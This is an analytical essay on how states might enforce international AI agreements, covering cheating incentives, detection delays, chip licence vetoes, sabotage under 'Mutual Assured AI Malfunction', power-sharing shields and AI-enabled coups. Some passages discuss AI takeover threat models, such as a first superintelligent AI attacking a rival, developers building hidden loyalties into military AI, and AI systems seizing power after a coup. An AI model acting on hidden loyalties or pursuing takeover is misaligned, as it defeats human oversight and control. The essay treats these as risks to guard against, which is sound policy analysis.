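Aarne and Petrie think it is reasonable to put the value of winning at no more than 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. The agreement would then hold unless a cheater had at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. Their figure for catastrophe draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They have less evidence for the value of winning. A state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size might put it between 2 and 10.

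If the other members discovered the cheating at once, the race would be even, and the cheater would have about a 50 per cent chance of winning. Fast detection can therefore sustain the agreement in the first two rows of the table, but not in the third. A government will see a prisoner's dilemma if it thinks it can race safely, values domination far above security, or expects a head start to decide the race. One such government is enough to undermine an agreement, because the others then have reason to race too.

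A leader might stay out of an agreement for the same reason. A leader that already had an 80 per cent chance of winning would refuse the terms that Aarne and Petrie consider reasonable. It would accept them if it put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, or if the laggard offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.

In theory, players who can read each other's decision rules can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed this in 2004 with a game in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other's program before it chooses. If both submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect", both cooperate, and a player who switches to a program that defects makes the opponent defect too. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. It works only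 if players use the rules they show. A government can show its rivals an order, or the instructions of an AI system, and then act on different ones. Chips that reliably reported which rules they enforced could provide some of the missing proof, but only about the chips themselves.

### Cooperation in simulated races

Games with human players give some idea of how agreements fare under pressure. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses up to two political actions and divides its research effort, either openly or in secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The most advanced technology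 in the game is AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

The teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop this AI together. When they did, the facilitator asked each team in secret whether it would comply. Cheating was harder if the teams had put more work into verification, but usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated anyway. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. When a team was about to deploy the AI, facilitators nearly always offered the team the chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team ever took it.

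The best results came when teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification. Even then, the facilitator usually rolled dice to decide whether the AI was safe.

This is weak evidence about governments. The three facilitators had helped design the game, and they drew the conclusions from their own recollections, with written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They don't say how many agreements the teams made or how many collapsed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, which makes it more like a prisoner's dilemma than a stag hunt. Sessions lasted four to five hours on average, so a player who betrayed an ally near the end had little time to suffer for it.

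### How much time the others have

The coalition can stop a cheater only if it detects the cheating and responds before the cheater gains a decisive lead.

Suppose a member starts level with the others and secretly works at three times their speed. The others take three months to detect the project and three more to stop it. In those six months the cheater makes 18 months of ordinary progress and the others make 6, so it leads by 12 months. If capability doubles every four months, that lead equals three doublings, which makes the cheater eight times as capable as the others.

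The lead equals the cheater's extra speed multiplied by the total delay.

| Cheater's speed | Detection plus response | Lead in ordinary progress | Cheater's capability compared with the others' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 2 months | 4 months | 2 times |
| 3 | 6 months | 12 months | 8 times |
| 3 | 12 months | 24 months | 64 times |
| 10 | 2 months | 18 months | 23 times |

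Nobody knows how large a lead would be decisive, and Kokotajlo's guess ranges from 0.3 to 3 years. A cheater moving at three times the others' speed would gain the shortest of those leads in about two months and the longest in 18 months. A coalition that took six months to detect and respond would be far too slow if the shortest lead were decisive, but would have a year to spare if only the longest were.

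A secret project is most likely to outpace the others if they have agreed to hold back, or if only the cheater has automated its research. Its speed might then keep rising. If the cheater worked three times as fast as the others for three months and six times as fast for the next three, it would end up 21 months ahead, instead of the 12 it would gain if its speed stayed at three times theirs.

Sharing technology makes cheating by a laggard more dangerous and cheating by a leader less so, because it brings both level with the other members before they cheat. Suppose six months of secret work gains a cheater 12 months on the rest. With sharing, it starts level and finishes 12 months ahead. Without sharing, a cheater that started eight months behind would finish four months ahead, and one that started eight months ahead would finish 20 months ahead.

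Sharing also helps the others respond. They know most of what the cheater knew when it began, so they have a better idea of what it is doing and can build defences sooner. They could also speed up their own research. If they doubled their speed as soon as they detected the project, the cheater would lead by 9 months at the end of the six months. If they tripled it, the lead would stay at 6 months.

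A coalition that responds to cheating by speeding up starts the race it wanted to prevent. Aarne and Petrie warn that an agreement based only on verification could collapse very suddenly. Every member would still have plenty of unrestricted chips and could immediately use them for the dangerous methods the agreement had banned.

### Expulsion and chip embargoes

Expelling the cheater stops the flow of shared technology, but the cheater keeps what it already has. Suppose a third of its speed in the illustration comes from the other members' results. If they expel it as soon as they detect the project, its speed drops from 3 to 2, but its lead still grows from 6 months to 9 while they organise a stronger response. Expulsion would hurt a member that relied on the coalition much more than one whose own research was advancing rapidly. It would probably also end inspections, just when the others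 most needed to know what the cheater was doing.

An embargo on chips could do more damage but would take longer. According to Aarne and Petrie, no country can yet make the most advanced AI chips by itself. They suggest that states could spread the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make them alone in future. The cheater's existing chips would keep working, though. If it had expected to double its stock every year, a three-month embargo would leave it with only about 16 per cent fewer chips than planned. After two years it would have 75 per cent fewer. An embargo could therefore stop the cheater from winning a long race, but would probably not stop a breakout that took six months.

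### A veto built into the chips

Aarne and Petrie describe a faster method. Tamper-resistant chips would work only with a current operating licence, and each bloc of states would have to sign the others' licences. Any bloc could then disable much of another's AI computing power by refusing to sign. This veto would mainly give lagging states the leverage to make a leader slow down or share its technology, and Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use it often.

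If licences lasted a month, the other members could stop the cheater's chips within one month of detecting the project instead of three, and the cheater's lead would be at most 8 months instead of 12. Even if the chips stopped immediately, the cheater would still have the 6-month lead it gained before anyone noticed, so a hardware veto can't make up for slow detection.

The veto could also help a cheater. A state that secretly found a way to run its own chips without a licence could shut down its rivals' chips by refusing to sign their licences. To prevent this, the agreement could let a majority of blocs extend a licence, but if there were only three blocs, two could then coerce the third by threatening not to extend its licence. If one signature were enough, a bloc could secretly extend its own old licence to avoid a new rule.

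Alternatively, chips with expired licences could keep doing ordinary work but not advanced AI research. This would make a veto less harmful to the public, and governments might find it easier to accept. Aarne and Petrie think this limit would be very hard to build into the first versions of these chips.

Chips could also enforce fixed rules without anyone using a veto, for example by blocking the training of models above a certain size. A government could not then leave the agreement just by deciding to. But if one side found a software flaw that let its chips bypass the rules, everyone else's chips would still be restricted. That would raise the cheater's chance of winning, the *P* in the earlier formula, and might make the agreement less stable than one that relied on inspection alone.

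States would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the chips. Two rival blocs could each supply a security processor, and the chip would lock if the processors disagreed. Inspectors could also take apart one in every thousand finished chips, which would give them a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered chips. But a veto would have no effect on the millions of AI chips that companies have already bought.

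### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Rivals could also sabotage the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. It argues that if a state tries to dominate the world with AI, its rivals will disable the project before it succeeds, because they would be in danger whether or not the state controlled its AI. The paper also argues that the AI powers are already in this position, and that this will deter them without a treaty as long as they all recognise it.

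A rival would escalate its attacks in stages, beginning by spying on the developers. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, which the developers might mistake for an ordinary fault. If this didn't work, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply over a network. The next step would be to bomb the data centre, and the one after that to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

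Hendrycks and colleagues think defending a large project against sabotage would be impractical. An underground data centre might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and saboteurs could get to it during construction. But sabotage has to come early to do much good, because it can't erase what the developers have learned, and they may have hidden copies of a finished model.

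Delaney estimates a roughly 25 per cent chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China carries out the attacks. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would do enough damage to cause a six-month delay, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. These are one researcher's judgements, but they suggest that a coalition shouldn't count on sabotage.

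Delaney points out that a state could add chips and enlarge its training runs so gradually that its rivals never had an obvious reason to act. He also gives the counterargument that uncertainty about what would trigger a response can deter a state. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but the possibility still makes it more careful. A coalition could reduce the problem of gradual growth by agreeing in advance on what counts as cheating, such as a training run above a set limit.

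### Whether rivals can see enough to time an attack

MAIM requires a state to recognise a dangerous project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that the victim can hardly miss. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that rivals can't reliably recognise such projects in time. They can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than leading American ones. DeepSeek released R1 publicly, and a company that wanted to hide its progress would presumably be harder to follow.

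AI Frontiers adds that progress may come in bursts that end before spies can detect them and governments can act. Intelligence agencies also have to watch many laboratories, some with several sites.

A government could miss a real threat or attack a harmless project. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, for example, and conclude that it was about to build superintelligence. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival is trying to break out. The intelligence services detect 80 per cent of real attempts, but also raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. An alarm would then have only about a 30 per cent chance of being real. If inspections reduced the false alarm rate to 1 per cent, that chance would rise to about 81 per cent.

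Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections instead of relying on spying. They suggest using AI inspectors that would report only violations, though they call the idea speculative. The AI Frontiers article objects that such tools might not exist in time. Sabotage therefore looks more useful as a threat behind an inspection agreement than as a replacement for one.

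### Fear of the other side's first move

A state that expects its rival to attack may decide to attack first, as in Bostrom's example of easily tracked submarines. The AI Frontiers article describes a similar spiral in AI, in which each side expects the other to strike if it suspects a breakthrough is near.

Suppose a state would suffer losses of 40 in a war if it struck first, 100 if its rival did, and none if there were peace. Waiting is better than striking only if the chance that the rival attacks is below 40 per cent. If the state could protect itself well enough to cut its losses from a rival's first strike to 50, waiting would be better as long as that chance was below 80 per cent.

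MAIM, by contrast, depends on AI projects staying vulnerable, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states formally agree not to fortify them. A state that disabled its rival's project might then pull ahead with its own. The rival's nuclear weapons would still be a strong reason not to try this. Delaney also expects that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably accept limits on its own.

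Secrecy doesn't remove the danger. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals can keep up with a project by stealing from it if their spies can get in, and have more reason to attack it if the spies can't. The rivals might hope that a limited strike on data centres would not lead to a wider war.

It is uncertain whether governments would attack a cheating member's programme. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the programme. It is also hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over work that appears harmless. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, but it never attacked.

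On the other hand, the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a state might take a similar risk if a rival's AI was clearly going through an intelligence explosion. Even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to attack in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues are especially worried about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China and the United States already dispute.

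A leader could try to reassure its rivals by promising to leave them alone after it won. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising came to think that a treaty protecting every state's autonomy was critical, because without one, losing players felt justified in attacking. But a state with a decisive advantage could break its promise without fear of punishment. Delaney suggests that the United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to create a replacement without this restriction. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit.

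Duettmann, Miller and Peterson propose spreading defensive power among many parties, but this also leaves each party with neighbours that might strike first. In *Gaming the Future*, they say they have no simple answer to this danger.

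## Whether the coalition could become the dominant power itself

A coalition that can disable a cheating member's chips, stop its supplies or sabotage its data centres could do the same to a country that never joined. The seventh premise is that the coalition won't use this power to rule other people, and that no member will take control of the coalition and do so.

To stop any outsider or breakaway member, the coalition has to be stronger than the strongest of them, and to be sure of success, it has to be able to beat all of them at once. But a group that can defeat all opposition has a decisive strategic advantage by definition. Sharing technology increases that advantage because it brings every member up to the level of the best while outsiders stay where they are. Everyone else's safety then depends on who controls the coalition.

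The objection is weaker if the members can't easily act together. The world's other countries could already defeat any single country if they all agreed to, but nobody calls this a decisive strategic advantage, because they have no common government and rarely agree. A coalition becomes more dangerous to outsiders as it gets better at making and carrying out joint decisions, but it needs that same ability to stop a cheater within weeks.

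The coalition might also dominate without fighting. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, while each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield would let countries import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their rules for AI. If coalition members controlled both the chip companies and the agency, they could decide which other countries had advanced AI.

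### Who decides who belongs

The founders have to make the first decision about which groups are pro-social, and they may choose conditions that suit themselves. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) suggests a basis for membership that avoids judging anyone's character. It lists alliances between enemies who feared a third party more than each other. Britain and France fought Russia together in the Crimean War, 39 years after their last war with each other. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. Churchill detested communism but welcomed the Soviet Union as an ally as soon as Germany invaded it.

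On this model, the United States and China could join because both were afraid of superintelligence. Shared fear makes admission easier, but as MIRI acknowledges, such alliances last only as long as the threat does. The Chinese civil war resumed after Japan's defeat, and the wartime allies against Germany were soon pointing nuclear weapons at each other. If an AI coalition broke up this way, its members would keep the technology they had shared.

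After a member joins, an election or a coup may also bring in leaders whom the other members would never have admitted. These leaders would inherit the technology, the inspectors' findings and a vote. The others could expel that member, but a hostile majority could use the same power to remove honest members and keep the coalition's institutions for itself.

### A shield that nobody controls alone

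The main answer to the objection about concentrated power is to divide the coalition's defences so that nobody controls all of them. The multipolar active shields described in the Foresight Institute chapter by Duettmann, Miller and Peterson are meant to do this. The shields would be separate automated systems that treat one another as possible threats and combine against any that attacks without cause, so no single system would have to be incorruptible.

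Soldiers may refuse to carry out an atrocity, and since the Nuremberg trials they have been expected to. Such machines would lack this safeguard, because a machine does what its controller tells it. The three writers expect machines that resist corrupt orders to take longer to build than obedient ones. Governments will therefore probably deploy the obedient ones first.

To make abuse harder, the members would publish the rules that govern the shield and test them in simulations. They would also switch on all its parts at the same time, because a member that switched on early would give the others a reason to strike first. Every armed drone would carry a recorder, and its footage would become public after a delay. The Foresight Institute chapter proposes accepting a 20-year delay at first and trying to negotiate a shorter one later. Footage released that late couldn't stop a takeover in progress,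 but it might worry officials who expected to be alive when it became public.

The chapter compares the shield to Ethereum, a blockchain whose many participants each check the same records. Any of them might be dishonest, but one that enters a false payment can't make the rest accept it. The comparison is limited because computers can reject a false record with almost no effort, while the honest parts of a shield may have to win a battle.

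They would also have to win it in time. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest in which the first powerful AI attacks the second as soon as it is ready. The second starts later and survives only if it finishes its defence before the attack comes. The first AI therefore wins if

time to prepare an attack < the second AI's lag + time to prepare a defence.

If an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 20, the second AI survives a lag of 5 days but not one of 15. If the defence takes longer than the attack, the second AI loses even with no lag. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that the first AI is likely to win. As in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, hackers have the edge when neither side has invested much, and the lag could be months while an attack takes only days.

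A coalition can improve these odds. Sharing technology shortens the lag, and a shield already in operation requires no preparation time, at least against the kinds of attack its designers foresaw. The shield would be less effective against a new weapon that a member had invented in secret.

In their Foresight Institute chapter, Duettmann, Miller and Peterson admit to a "great fear" that the shield is "itself a permanent military takeover". A government able to build the monitoring system could leave out its restraints, as the NSA did after cancelling ThinThread. The United States and China would have to give up considerable military power for the shield to be balanced, and the chapter gives no convincing reason why they would.

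The three writers would still try to divide control, because they expect automated surveillance and robotic weapons to arrive whatever anyone does, and think these systems will otherwise have no internal checks. People who think governments could still ban or limit such weapons have less reason to take that risk. The writers don't promise that a balance would last. They note that the settlement after the Peace of Westphalia in 1648 kept dozens of European powers in balance for a long time, then collapsed.

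### How many members must agree

If control is divided, the coalition must decide how many members have to approve before the shield uses force. Suppose a coalition has five members with one vote each. Each member has an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, and corrupt members work together. They can misuse the shield if they have enough votes to activate it, and they can block it if the honest members have too few votes to activate it alone.

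| Votes needed to act | Chance that corrupt members can misuse the shield | Chance that corrupt members can block it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

If each of the five members has an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one is. That member could start an attack if any member can act alone, or protect an attacker with its veto if all five must agree. Requiring three votes reduces both risks to about 0.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for trusting a single member.

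The coalition could use different thresholds for different decisions. Two votes might be enough to pause a suspicious training run for a week, since a wrongful pause does limited harm. Expelling a member or bombing a data centre might need four votes.

A vote protects people only if the members who win it can enforce the result. If the five members were equally strong, and attack and defence were evenly matched, two corrupt members would lose a fight against three honest ones. But if the technology made each attacker worth two defenders, the corrupt pair would win whatever the voting rules. The chance of at least two corrupt members is 8.1 per cent, so the shield would be more than nine times as likely to fail as it would be if three corrupt members were needed to defeat it.

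Shared suppliers are just as serious a problem. Suppose two members run their parts of the shield on the same company's AI model, and the 10 per cent is the chance that someone has tampered with the model. Either both members become corrupt or neither does, and the chance of a corrupt majority rises from 0.9 to 2.8 per cent. If three members use that model, it rises to 10 per cent, the same as trusting one member with everything. If all five use it, the chance of misuse is 10 per cent even when decisions must be unanimous.

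Sharing technology therefore both supports and undermines the seventh premise. It keeps members at a comparable level, so that none can overpower the rest, but it also encourages them to use the same designs. Members could pay to keep some systems different, but they would find it harder to avoid relying on the same chip suppliers.

The odds also get worse with time. Suppose each government starts out honest but has a 2 per cent chance each year of turning corrupt, and none recovers. The chance that at least three of the five are corrupt is 4.6 per cent after 10 years and 42 per cent after 30. Corrupt governments do sometimes fall, so these figures overstate the risk, but they would be close to accurate for a coalition whose members had lost the means to remove bad leaders.

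### Ownership by an international authority

In 1946 the United States considered a different arrangement for nuclear technology, in which no country would own the dangerous parts. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, by a group that included the diplomat Dean Acheson and the public-power administrator David Lilienthal, proposed an Atomic Development Authority. The authority would first take control of uranium and thorium supplies, and later own and run the plants that made material for bombs, including the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Countries could still do safer work, such as research with radioactive tracers.

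The group preferred ownership to inspection alone because it thought that competition between nations over atomic energy would make nuclear war more likely. It also recognised that someone might seize the Authority's property. The founding charter would therefore spread plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a strategic balance. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would recognise the warning and could respond by using the plants on their own territory.

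This plan deals with the concentration objection by specifying where the equipment is located as well as who votes on it. It would work less well for AI because a government that seized one of five data centres would get a fifth of the chips, but might also get a complete copy of the coalition's best model.

The transition to international ownership was harder to make fair than the final arrangement. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, though the group expected this to change profoundly within 5 to 20 years in any case. Under the group's plan, the United States would have released its secrets in stages as the Authority took on new tasks. The bombs, plants and stockpiles would have stayed in the United States for much of the transition, and the group assured American readers that their country would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down.

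Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. According to EBSCO's summary, his Authority would manage any facility that could produce atomic weapons and would inspect peaceful research. Baruch also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy existing weapons first, and to keep its veto. In December the Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet consent.

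The Commission had six permanent members: the United States, Britain, France, China, Canada and the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders could expect to lose most votes in any authority with a similar membership. As the voting illustration shows, a majority rule offers little protection to a member that expects the others to vote together. But it is hard to know how much the fear of being outvoted decided the outcome, because the Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb and may not have wanted to stop under any voting rule.

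### One world government

A singleton would have no rivals to race against or fight, and it could police the cheap weapons that Bostrom warns about in his vulnerable world hypothesis. It need not be cruel, since Bostrom's term covers a democratic world government as well as a dictatorship, but nobody could remove it if it became cruel.

Even a well-meaning world government could fail, and Hanson objects that it would fail everywhere at once, leaving no other power to carry on. According to the Foresight Institute chapter, the temptation to create such a government is Hanson's best guess for the Great Filter, a hypothetical obstacle that would explain why no alien civilisation has reached us.

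Hanson's argument depends on separate powers failing independently. If a world government had a 5 per cent chance of destroying itself in a century, ten independent powers with the same chance each would almost certainly not all destroy themselves. But if the ten also had an 8 per cent chance of a war that destroyed them all, the world government would be safer. The case for many powers therefore needs a reason to expect that they won't fight such a war.

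Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reach a similar view about AI. If each superintelligent AI had a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, and one defeated all the others, there would be a 90 per cent chance that people were at the mercy of an AI that didn't share them. If many AIs survived, about a tenth would share human values and could bargain for people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer that many survive, unless the AIs would fight for so long that people became casualties.

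The example is about keeping some allies when most powerful parties are hostile, and it doesn't show that a shield would work in such a world. If five members each had a 90 per cent chance of being corrupt, a three-vote rule would put the corrupt side in charge 99 per cent of the time. Majority voting makes a coalition more reliable than its members only if each of them is more likely to be honest than corrupt.

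### A democratic alliance that seeks the lead

Some writers want a particular group of countries to take the lead and keep it. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei described an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently in the stronger position.

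The entente deliberately gives up the seventh premise, since its members would try to gain the superiority that mutual inspection is meant to prevent. Amodei acknowledged that the lead might be temporary, but in the passage that *The Hopium Wars* quotes, he doesn't say what would end it. Outsiders would have to trust the members to share the benefits once nobody could force them to.

In that 2024 essay, the physicist Max Tegmark argues mainly that the entente would lose control of its own AI. He says that if democracies race, China will too, and both will neglect safety. He thinks people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so he calls the competition a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either builds AGI. He expects it to end in an "eternal 1984" with a machine as Big Brother.

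Tegmark proposes developing "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps with specific tasks, as fast as national safety standards allow. Companies could not build AGI until they could give numerical guarantees of its safety, like those that regulators require for jet engines and nuclear reactors. He thinks each country would adopt such standards out of self-interest, but he then wants the United States and China to join in "strong-arming the rest of the world" into following them. That could be a sensible way to enforce safety, but smaller countries would have the same concern about these two powers as about the entente.

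One reader of *The Hopium Wars* thought the disagreement was mainly about whether losing control of AI is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule. Suppose racing would raise the chance of losing control from 5 to 20 per cent and cut the chance of permanent authoritarian rule from 40 to 10 per cent. In that case, racing is the better choice unless losing control is more than twice as bad as permanent authoritarian rule. Tegmark would consider the 20 per cent too low, because he thinks control will very probably fail if companies keep scaling up quickly.

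Belfield proposes a milder alliance, in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train the most advanced AI together in highly secure facilities. He thinks this could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one company or country. His plan allows for agreements with adversaries, but only in the last of its five phases, when the alliance might have little reason to offer them much.

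Amodei has since focused more on how democracies might use AI. The Decoder reports that in a January 2026 essay he said they should use it only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic opponents, and worried about too few "fingers on the button". By September he was calling for the industry to pace frontier development.

### Spreading defences to everyone

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, would rather make people hard to dominate than choose a dominant power. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he called for faster progress on technologies that help people defend themselves without giving a central authority more power. His examples include secure software and better protection against airborne disease. He called the approach "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic.

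Altman and Musk had also argued in 2015 for putting AI in many hands, but Buterin is more selective about which technologies to speed up. His approach is useful to a coalition because defences protect outsiders from the coalition itself. A country with secure computers and a reliable supply of vaccines is harder for anyone to threaten.

A coalition could make its promise not to dominate more believable by giving its best defences to non-members. Sharing them would help most where cheap defences exist, but it would reduce the coalition's power to coerce cheaters.

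### Seizing power inside one member

A balance of power between countries doesn't stop a small group from taking over one of them. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could make such a takeover much easier. Anyone seizing a country has always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems can do this work, the plotters may need almost no human help.

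Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this might happen. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader alone. A developer could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

A coalition could make such a coup more likely by giving its technology only to national leaders. In the voting illustration, if AI doubled each member's chance of being corrupt from 10 to 20 per cent, the chance of a corrupt majority would rise almost sevenfold, from 0.9 to 5.8 per cent.

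The remedy is to apply mutual inspection within countries too. Legislatures, courts and independent auditors could have access to the same AI as the executive and check it for hidden loyalties. The coalition could make this a condition of receiving technology. But governments that already resist foreign inspectors in their laboratories would probably object even more to foreign rules about who commands their armies.

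A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotters might not stay in charge. They would have to trust their AI systems to seize power for them, and would have few loyal people left to check what the systems were doing. If the systems had aims of their own, the coup would give them a good opportunity to take over. Preventing human coups may therefore also reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

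A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence tries to address power inside countries as well as between them. It starts from the premise that competition would continue even if every country had equal AI, because each government would still be under pressure to automate its economy, army and administration faster than the others. As leaders came to need fewer workers, taxpayers and soldiers, they would have less reason to listen to their citizens, much as rulers with large oil revenues do today.

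Under the proposal, an international organisation would hold most of the computing power for advanced AI at a few closely monitored sites. It would develop AI there and let countries use it for approved purposes, so anyone planning a coup would have no private supply of advanced AI. To keep the organisation from becoming a dictator, the proposal limits what it may do with advanced AI and gives its members ways to stop it. Perhaps 30 per cent of them, acting together, could switch off any dangerous system. As a last resort, a single country could bomb the sites, which would be far from cities so that few people would die.

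In a coalition of five, a 30 per cent threshold means two votes. By the earlier table, there would be an 8.1 per cent chance that corrupt members could force a shutdown, but only a 0.05 per cent chance that they could prevent one. That threshold is reasonable if a wrongful shutdown does little harm, but not if hospitals and power grids depend on the AI. Bombing the sites, like other late sabotage, would achieve little once somebody had copied the models.

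The weakest part of the proposal is how the organisation would get its members. It suggests that France, Britain or other willing countries warn that they may act against advanced AI projects outside the arrangement. They would begin with economic pressure and could go as far as missile strikes, but the warnings would not specify exactly what would trigger each step. The proposal presents these as warnings made in self-defence, paired with an offer that would benefit everyone, but expresses uncertainty about whether the approach would do more good than harm. Governments that received such a warning might join, or might speed up their own projects and move them underground.
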